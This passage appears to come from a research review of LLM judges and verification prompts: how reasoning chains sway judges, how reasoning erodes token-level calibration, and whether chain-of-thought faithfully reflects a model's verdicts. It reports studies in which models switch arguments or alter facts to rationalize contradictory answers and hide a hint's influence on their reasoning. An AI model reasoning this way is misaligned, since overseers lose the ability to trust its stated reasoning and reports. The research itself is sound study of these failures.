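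The wording of the prompt may have contributed. "Uncertain" covered both answers that seemed wrong to a judge and answers that were only doubtful, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains often express doubt. In one, about when Toyota first came to the United States, the model answers 1958 but adds that some sources might give 1957, which is the answer in the key. A judge that reads such a chain has good reason to be less sure, even when the final answer is right.

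Claude's gain also depended on which model had written the answers. When Claude saw the reasoning as well as the answer, its agreement with the answer key stayed at 77.2% for Qwen3-14B, fell from 73.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-32B, and fell from 90.0% to 55.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek drop occurred because Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12% without the reasoning. GPT-4o's agreement fell similarly, from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer.

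On GSM8K, showing weak judges the reasoning greatly raised their agreement with the answer key, but this is weak evidence that they judged better. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 99.0% of the answers, and 94.0% of them were right. On a set of 140 answers to MATH500 problems, half of them right, showing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

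To find out what in the reasoning influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to each chain, such as the fact that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. The answers stayed the same, so verdicts based only on correctness shouldn't have changed. When the sentences came at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The effect was usually smaller when they came at the end. False sentences usually lowered acceptance more than true ones, but adding more false sentences didn't reliably lower it further.

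The judges evidently responded both to what the reasoning showed about the answer and to how smoothly it read. This is somewhat reasonable, since smooth reasoning is some evidence of a correct answer. But a chain of reasoning can be coherent and still rest on a false first sentence. When asked who appears in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B assigned the song to the wrong album and then gave a consistent account based on the wrong woman.

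Seeing the reasoning can also sway a model that judges its own answers. In a further test, each Qwen3 model answered a question and gave its verdict in the same reply, with its reasoning still in the text. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way. When it judged its answers separately, it accepted 61.7% with the reasoning in view and 53.7% without it. Seeing the reasoning seems to have affected its verdicts more than knowing that the answers were its own.

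Tu and colleagues let their judges output only a verdict, so the judges had to evaluate a long argument in a single pass. A judge that first solved the problem without seeing the argument might be harder to mislead, at least on questions it can answer, but the experiment did not test this.

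## How much uncertainty survives the reasoning?

A model that writes out its reasoning before a verdict usually ends up with a probability of "True", or P(True), close to 0 or 1, even when another sampled chain of reasoning would have led to the opposite verdict. Suppose the model has to judge whether 83 × 97 is 8,051, and its chain ends with "so the product is 8,051 and the proposed answer is right". Answering "False" would contradict the sentence it has just written. P(True) therefore mostly measures how well the verdict fits the preceding text, which already contains the conclusion. If the model was uncertain, that uncertainty affected which chain it wrote, before it reached the verdict.

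### A verdict token that repeats the text

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tried to use the verdict token to detect whether a judge had been uncertain. The judges read a claim and a set of evidence, then chose one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. They often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the evidence pointed both ways. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

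Xu recorded the token probabilities for 279 verdicts by gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. If "conflicting" had been a close second, its token should have had a noticeable probability, but it was not among the 20 most likely tokens in the 57 cases where the model picked a side although the answer key listed "conflicting". The required output format put a reasoning field before the verdict, so Xu argues that the verdict token only records a decision the model has already made in prose.

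The model may have found evidence against its verdict even when it gave these probabilities. In another condition, Xu had the judges list the supporting and opposing evidence before giving a verdict. gpt-oss-120b still picked a side on 58 of the conflicting claims, and for 27 of those 58 its list included evidence against the side it picked.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tracked how this certainty built up. They had models classify messages as safe or unsafe, and also judge whether an answer agreed with the documents supplied with it, which is close to a verification prompt. They cut a chain off after each token and read the classification probabilities to see what the verdict would have been at that point. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% by the end of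 the chain.

The same climb appeared when they averaged over many false alarms. Some of it was inevitable, because they had selected messages that ended with a probability above 0.5, and such messages tend to start lower. But the extreme scores also appeared outside the false alarms. In a Llama model fine-tuned for safety classification, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9 with reasoning, whereas scores between 0.3 and 0.7 were common without it.

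Extreme scores make it hard to keep false alarms rare. With reasoning and a cutoff of 0.5, the fine-tuned model caught 76.9% of the unsafe messages, averaged over nine test sets, but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the cutoff until the model flagged at most 1% of the safe messages, it caught only 13.8% of the unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% under the same limit. Reasoning generally made the models more accurate, but the remaining errors scored as high as the correct verdicts, so a stricter cutoff removed correct verdicts along with errors.

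Reasoning has a similar effect on calibration in multiple-choice questions. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer the MMLU exam questions directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. All seven were more confident after reasoning, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Calibration error increased for five of the models. It fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, since reasoning also made them more accurate.

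To remove the effect of accuracy, Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any change in calibration must come from the model's confidence. Reasoning increased the calibration error for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning is flawed. In one example, a model had to say which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It reasoned that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia, and then gave bradycardia as the answer. The answer was correct, and the model was about 10 percentage points more confident in it than when it had answered directly. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces part of the excess confidence to particular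 expressions in the reasoning, and reports that suppressing them improved calibration.

Some information about uncertainty may remain in the answer token's probability, although it can be hard to see. Fu and colleagues describe a wrong answer that had a probability of 94% after a coherent but mistaken chain of reasoning, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rose with the token probability but stayed well below it, except at probabilities above 0.99999. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost the same, but they correspond to logit gaps of 6.9 and 11.5. Anyone ranking answers by these probabilities should therefore keep the logits instead of rounding the probabilities. Even the logits can't recover the uncertainty that the model resolved by writing one chain of reasoning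 instead of another.

### Averaging over chains

To recover that doubt, an observer has to average over several sampled chains, as the generative verifier does. If p(r) is the value of P(True) after chain r, the average estimates the model's overall P(True), written P:

P = sum over chains r of (probability of chain r) × p(r)

The uncertainty in a verdict has two parts. Code the verdict as 1 for "True" and 0 for "False", and ignore all other tokens. If the model samples a chain and then a verdict, the variance of the result is P × (1 − P), which splits as follows:

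P × (1 − P) = mean of p(r) × (1 − p(r)) + variance of p(r) across chains

The first term on the right is the uncertainty within chains, meaning the uncertainty that remains in the verdict token once the chain is complete. The second is the disagreement between chains. The first term equals the mean of p(r) minus the mean of p(r)², and the second equals the mean of p(r)² minus P², so they add up to P − P², which confirms the formula.

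Suppose seven of ten reasoning chains end with a P(True) of 0.99 and the other three with 0.01. The mean is 0.696, so the total variance of the yes/no answer is 0.696 × 0.304, or about 0.212. Within each chain, the variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.010. The remaining 0.202, about 95% of the total, comes from differences between chains. Someone who sampled only one chain would see either 0.99 or 0.01 and conclude that the model was almost certain.

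Now suppose that all ten chains end at 0.696. The mean and the total variance are the same as before, but all the variance is within the chains, so one chain is enough to reveal it. A direct verdict is similar because it has no chain to vary, so all the uncertainty is in the verdict token. Reasoning can therefore move a model's uncertainty from the verdict token to the choice of chain without changing the total.

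The reasoning chains have to be sampled, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token and so, in principle, produces the same chain every time. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also reduces variety, though less severely, because it favours the more likely chains and may hide a minority that reach the opposite verdict.

Averaging confidence across reasoning chains also makes sense only if every chain is about the same claim. A verification prompt ensures this by fixing the candidate answer. When a model writes its own answer and then rates it, different chains may reach different answers, so their mean confidence isn't a confidence in any one of them. *CALIBER* (2026) addresses this by training a model to give two estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it will answer the question correctly across chains. After reasoning, it estimates whether the answer it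 reached is right. An experiment that swapped the two training targets suggests that using the right target for each estimate matters most on questions unlike those used in training.

When most chains end near 0 or 1, averaging their probabilities is almost the same as counting their verdicts, so the binomial standard error for counted replies, √(P(1 − P)/n), is a good guide to how many chains a stable average needs. In the example with seven chains at 0.99, the standard error with ten chains is 0.142 for averaging probabilities and 0.145 for counting verdicts.

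| Overall P(True) | 5 chains | 10 chains | 32 chains | 100 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

About 25 chains keep the standard error at or below 0.1 for any value of P, and about 100 keep it at or below 0.05. Even with 100 chains, a 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. Very small samples are misleading because they often show no disagreement. If 70% of chains end in "True", three chains will all agree 37% of the time, and ten chains about 3% of the time.

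Sampling a hundred chains per answer takes a lot of compute, and many uses don't require it. Someone who only wants to know whether a model firmly favors yes or no can stop much earlier than someone who needs to tell 0.7 from 0.8. Chegini and colleagues found a less compute-intensive compromise for their classifiers, combining the scores obtained with and without reasoning. The combined score kept most of the accuracy of the reasoning score and the better ranking of the no-reasoning score at low false-alarm rates. It doesn't estimate P, though, because the direct verdict comes from a different prompt and may rest on different information.

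### Judges with and without reasoning

If reasoning moves uncertainty out of the final token, a judge whose score depends on that token's probabilities might do better without reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using four models and two collections of paired responses, RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which people had marked the better response. In most of their tests, the judge scored each response from 1 to 9, either in separate prompts or with both responses in view. Wang and colleagues then compared using the mode, which is the most likely score, with using the mean, which weights every score by its probability.

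The mean of the judge's score distribution did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the mode produces many ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's was the same in 35%. In those tied pairs, the better response had the higher mean score 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. The less likely scores therefore contained information about the judge's preference that the written score alone omits.

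Reasoning made the score distributions narrower. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, the average standard deviation was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without it, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Narrower distributions leave less information for the mean to capture, and judges that scored responses did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases where Wang and colleagues used the mean. Reasoning usually helped when the judge stated which response it preferred instead of scoring them. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs judged correctly using the mean.

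| Judge | Separate scores, with reasoning | Separate scores, without | Stated preference, with reasoning | Stated preference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The three small models needed reasoning to choose between two responses, and without it Prometheus 2 did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o did better without reasoning here, but slightly better with it on MT-Bench (87.3% versus 85.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is harder than scoring one, and that a small model therefore gains more from reasoning than it loses from the narrower distribution.

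The measurements don't show that reasoning made the judges more certain overall. The judges wrote only one chain of reasoning per prompt, by greedy decoding, so the standard deviation of 0.039 covers only the uncertainty within that chain, whereas 0.103 covers all the uncertainty of a judge that writes no chain. Sampling several chains might have restored much of the lost spread, and perhaps the lost accuracy, but the experiment didn't test this.

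The results are also limited as evidence about verification because the judges rated the quality of responses, which is partly a matter of taste, rather than the correctness of answers, and their reasoning was only a brief explanation. A calculation can show that an answer is wrong, but a short comment on a response's tone is unlikely to settle how good the response is. The generative verifier, which checked mathematics, did gain from reasoning.

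### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

A single longer chain of reasoning could replace averaging over many chains if its confidence were trustworthy, but studies disagree on whether it is. Most of them measured verbalized confidence, which the model outputs in words or numbers, instead of the probability of a verdict token.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, considered how confident it was, and chose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 settings, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure. The settings covered factual questions as well as mathematics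 and other reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call slow thinking, which includes exploring alternatives and backtracking. In their example, a model answering a question about ancient Athens becomes less confident in Cleisthenes when it considers Pericles, then more confident again when it rejects Pericles. They too cut chains off partway, and found that the reasoning models became better calibrated as their chains went on, while the ordinary models did not. Removing the slow thinking from the chains made calibration worse. Prompting the models to reason about their confidence helped only a little.

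Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found large gains in mathematics and science. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the calibration error was 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.240 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model built on Qwen2.5 and trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Accuracy also rose, from 9.7% to 65.7%. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence was at most 0.85 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. If both were overconfident throughout, as seems likely, their mean confidence was close to these limits. In that case, the reasoning model was no more cautious than the other, and its calibration improved because it solved more problems. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.695, which is better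 evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning within reasoning models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five collections of questions, including graduate-level science and short factual questions. The models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and they became more overconfident as the reasoning effort went from low to high. The increase was largest on wrong answers, but this is hard to interpret because greater effort also corrects some errors, and the remaining ones may be those with the most convincing arguments.

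Mei and colleagues had a model review an earlier chain of reasoning and state its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. Looking for flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports growing overconfidence, but it measures a model's estimates of experts' confidence, not the model's confidence in its own answers. For statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the scientists had labelled their confidence low, medium, high or very high. As its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with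 a budget of 320 tokens. The result is evidence that reasoning can make claims look better established than they are, but a model that predicts "very high" too often may still assign that prediction a low probability of being correct.

The most recent study, Kale's *Beyond Calibration* (2026), finds effects in both directions. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it, and then showed them their answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The second question is a verification prompt answered with a percentage instead of yes or no. The table gives calibration error without reasoning and then with it, both for this study and for Zeng and colleagues, who compared ordinary models with reasoning models.

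| Comparison | Mathematics | Puzzles | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.472 → 0.152 | 0.623 → 0.702 |
| Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.570 → 0.136 | 0.389 → 0.081 | 0.515 → 0.324 |
| Kale, GPT-5.4 before and after answering | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.195 → 0.194 |
| Kale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after answering | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.071 → 0.077 |

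The type of task explains part of the conflict. In mathematics, where there is usually something to work out, reasoning lowered the error in all four comparisons. The size of the gain in Kale's study is uncertain because the 95% intervals before and after reasoning overlap for both models, but Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500, equivalent to guessing, to 0.791.

The other two columns fit the pattern less well. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated after answering and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became clearly worse, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the task. Kale suggests that extended reasoning sometimes produces false certainty. But the study limited output to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard puzzle and may have cut off some of the reasoning.

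Even with the same two models, the result can reverse from one set of factual questions to another. Yoon and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The reasoning model had a lower calibration error on TriviaQA, at 0.042 compared with 0.129, but a higher one on SimpleQA, as the table shows. One difference between the sets is difficulty, as both models answered more than 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but less than 8% of the SimpleQA questions. Two further sets of factual questions fit this pattern. The reasoning model was better calibrated on one where the models got about half the answers right, and worse on one where they got about 36% right.

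Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies used different prompts and Zeng and colleagues counted only questions that a model attempted. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 of the factual questions and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76, so the reasoning model's average includes many questions that the ordinary model did not attempt. The reasoning model's failure to decline these questions shows poor self-knowledge, and it also makes the two calibration errors hard to compare.

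Another possible explanation is that some reasoning helps but more of it hurts. This would reconcile the findings of Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, with those of Mei and colleagues, who increased the effort of models that were already reasoning. But Gemini's overestimates of expert confidence grew with the first few hundred tokens of reasoning, while a similar amount raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80 in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025). Studies of numerical estimates don't show a consistent decline at higher effort either. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which had models forecast quantities as ranges, found that more effort generally improved calibration, though hardly at all for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant overall trend. Four of its nine reasoning models showed significant effects, but not all in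 the same direction.

It would be a mistake to apply any of these gains directly to P(True). Chegini and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence on the same tasks, and reasoning affected them in opposite ways. At low rates of false alarms, it made token probabilities less useful and stated confidence modestly more useful. (Token probabilities were still much the better of the two. On several test sets, stated confidence caught nothing at all when false alarms had to stay below 1%.)

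*Read Your Own Mind* suggests why stated confidence can benefit from reasoning. It compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Stated confidence almost matched semantic entropy after 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions and 3,500 on mathematical ones. A separate model could recover essentially the same signal from the reasoning alone. When a chain of reasoning considers several answers, it contains some of the disagreement that would otherwise appear only between samples. The model can take those alternatives into account when it states a percentage, but it produces a verdict token after it has already chosen among them.

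## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict or justify it?

A chain of thought can come before a verdict without producing it. Suppose a model reasons about whether George Washington was president before Thomas Jefferson and ends with "yes". It may have leaned towards "yes" from the start because of what it learned in training, in which case it would have given the same answer without the reasoning. The reasoning may instead have changed the verdict, for example by bringing up dates that contradicted the model's first inclination. Or the form of the question may have made the model lean towards "yes", for example because it tends to say "yes" whenever a prompt asks whether one thing came before another, and the model then wrote reasons to fit.

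Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. The text alone doesn't reveal that process, so they change the prompt or the reasoning and see what happens to the verdict. They can reverse the question ("Was Jefferson president before Washington?"), cut the reasoning short and ask for a verdict, or add a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is "no".

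| Source of the verdict | Reversed question | Reasoning cut short | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learned in training | Opposite verdict | Same verdict | Little change if the lean is strong |
| The written reasoning | Opposite verdict, if the reasoning is sound | Uncertain or different verdict | Any change shows up in the reasoning |
| The wording of the question | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict may follow the hint while the reasoning never mentions it |

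Cutting the reasoning short can't show whether a verdict comes from knowledge or from a habit triggered by the wording, because the verdict is already present early on in both cases. Reversing the question, by asking whether the answer is incorrect instead of correct, can help distinguish them. The test is imperfect because a model may give the same yes or no to both versions through unsound reasoning as well as habit.

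Two experiments from 2023 introduced most of these tests. Turpin and colleagues altered irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the order of the options. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often changed their answers and then wrote logical-sounding reasoning that hid the cause. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself. They truncated the chains of thought of Claude models, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that even models trained to reason acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

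### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Hints and edited chains are artificial, so they don't show whether models rationalize when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first posted in 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used only plain questions. They built 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", from 29 collections of facts about places, books, films, songs and people. They chose fairly obscure subjects and removed pairs that seemed ambiguous or where the values being compared were too close. They had 15 frontier models and one purely pretrained model answer each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

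They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which book is shorter, the model's answers deviated from an even split of "yes" and "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that general tendency.

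One question in each pair has the answer "yes" and the other "no", so a model that is always right says "yes" in 10 of its 20 replies. If a model's accuracy on the two kinds of question differs by 50 points or more, at least 15 of its 20 replies are the same word.

Chance could produce some of these pairs. A model that said "yes" at random 55% of the time would reach 15 or more "yes" replies in about 5.5% of pairs. To check, Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 replies per question for the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so most were not due to chance.

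The table gives the percentage of unfaithful pairs for some of the models, both when they had to answer "yes" or "no" and when the prompt also allowed "N/A".

| Model | Yes or no only | "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 12.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 1.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 | 2.01 |
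| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04 | Not tested |

Models trained to think at length did better than their counterparts, as the two DeepSeek models and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet settings show. The rate of 0.04% represents only two pairs, but it makes the model look somewhat better than it is. With the short thinking budget, Claude gave no usable answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the long budget. With the long budget, it sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" where it had declined to answer with the short one.

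Allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate of contradictions in four of the five models tested. The rate halved for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell almost to zero for ChatGPT-4o. Arcuschin and colleagues call the reduction slight, which is fair for GPT-4o-mini but understates those two drops. The small increase for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is within the margin of error. For some models, then, a good share of the contradictions arose because the prompt forced a choice.

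Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the low rates. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of the pairs that had passed the filter, about 2% looked ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for nine of the 15 frontier models (counting the three Claude 3.7 Sonnet settings separately). One published example compares the areas of Pavlohrad and Mérida, but Mérida's area is 27 square kilometres in the Spanish Wikipedia and 59 in the English one. Ambiguous questions might explain many of the unfaithful pairs in the best models, but they can't explain a rate of 13%.

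### Changed facts and switched arguments

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 replies. It typically gave the latitudes that settle the question, about 23° north for the river and about 24° south for the salt flat. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 replies. Many of those replies included the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

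For one question, the model applied the standard that places on different continents can't be south of one another. For the other, it compared latitudes. Either standard is defensible, and someone who really believed the first could consistently answer "no" to both questions. The evidence of rationalization is that the model switched standards in a way that produced "no" both times.

In other cases, the model kept the same standard but changed the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. All 25 replies put *Taal* later, but when the question was reversed, 23 of 25 put *Puratchikkaaran* later. The model always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it, whichever matched its answer. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model replied that it had no specific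 information if thinking was off, but gave dates from 1987 to 2013 if thinking was on. It expressed uncertainty in 32% of its thinking but never in its final answers.

Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the facts changed without a switch in argument in a median of 52% of pairs. The argument switched in a median of 45%, including 18% in which the facts stayed the same. These shares are rough because another model sorted the pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues report only moderate agreement on the categories.

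Written reasoning can also fail to support a correct verdict. In a separate experiment on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had to find every exponent n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tested one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then concluded that only n = 1 works, writing that it had examined the constraints carefully. The answer is correct, but nothing the model wrote proves it. When given the same step in a fresh chat, the model labelled it an obviously invalid deduction. A verification prompt about a single step can therefore expose a gap that the model did not flag while writing the solution.

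### Rationalization or recall?

Arcuschin and colleagues consider a rival explanation for the contradictory pairs. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. If so, the reasoning would produce each verdict, even though the two conflict.

They reply that the changes are too selective, with a correct value often appearing for one question and an incorrect one for its reverse, and that recall can't explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts but argued differently. The 18% of pairs with only switched arguments support the second reply. The other pairs are less clear, because if the wording affects recall, it could easily produce a correct date for one question and an incorrect one for the other. The errors' agreement with the model's general tendency doesn't help either, because the third criterion selected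 only pairs where they agreed.

The other reply comes from probing Llama 3.3 70B. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's internal activations. Here, the probe used activations from when Llama processed the prompt, before any reasoning, to predict how often Llama would say "yes" to that type of question. On collections of facts not seen in training, the best probe explained 67% of the variation in this bias.

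That result fits the view that the bias is partly present before the reasoning starts. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is the best result from a search over many layers and token positions, and the probe predicted the tendency for a type of question, not the verdict on any one question. The researchers also did not alter the activations to see whether the bias changed. They call the evidence preliminary and don't claim to have settled the direction of cause and effect.

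Whether the reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it matters less than it first appears for finding out what the model believes. If the model's answer puts the release of *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 under one prompt and after 1999 under another, the model has no stable view of the date in either case.

### How a strong first answer affects the reasoning

A lean can also come from the model's first impression of the answer. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities of the answer options without reasoning as a stand-in for the model's initial belief, and measured its strength by the entropy of those probabilities:

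normalised entropy = −(1 / log n) × sum over the n options of p × log p

Lower entropy means a stronger initial belief. The entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if the options are equally likely. For a yes/no verdict, a P(True) of 0.95 gives an entropy of 0.29, and a P(True) of 0.60 gives 0.97.

On everyday knowledge questions, Mistral-7B was more likely to stay right or stay wrong after reasoning if its initial belief was strong. In those cases it also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, which focused on supporting one answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. When its initial belief was weak, its answer depended more on the quality of the reasoning.

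Wan and colleagues then gave one model's reasoning to a second model and had it answer. They chose questions where the reasoning was enough to support an answer but the second model had initially preferred a different one. The table shows how often the second model chose the answer the reasoning supported.

| Questions | Model answering | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
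| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |

Strong initial beliefs were clearly harder to shift. That alone doesn't show bias, because those beliefs may have been well supported and the other model's reasoning may have been wrong. Mistral-7B also kept many of its confident wrong answers, which is better evidence of bias. The study tested small models and didn't include any trained to reconsider their answers at length.

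The pattern could help explain why reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%, but on CommonsenseQA accuracy fell slightly, from 71.1% to 69.0%. A first impression of an algebra problem is usually a poor guide to the answer, so the model has less of an initial view to justify in its reasoning.

### Is the verdict there before the reasoning?

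In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested two-way judgments, which are close to verification prompts. Five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters judged, for example, whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether a statement contained an anachronism. Probes predicted the final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning. Their AUROC for separating final "yes" answers from "no" answers was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and for judgments of social behaviour. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most.

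A probe could detect something that correlates with the answer without causing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found while the model was writing. This reversed correct answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model wrote false premises that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, its premises stayed true but its conclusion no longer followed from them. The researchers acknowledge that they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

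A model can lean toward an answer early and still be swayed by the reasoning that follows. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model.

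An early lean toward one answer could reflect the model's knowledge rather than the form of the question. Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which the model can apply as soon as it has read the sentence. Only a reversed question could distinguish this early knowledge from a bias toward answering yes.

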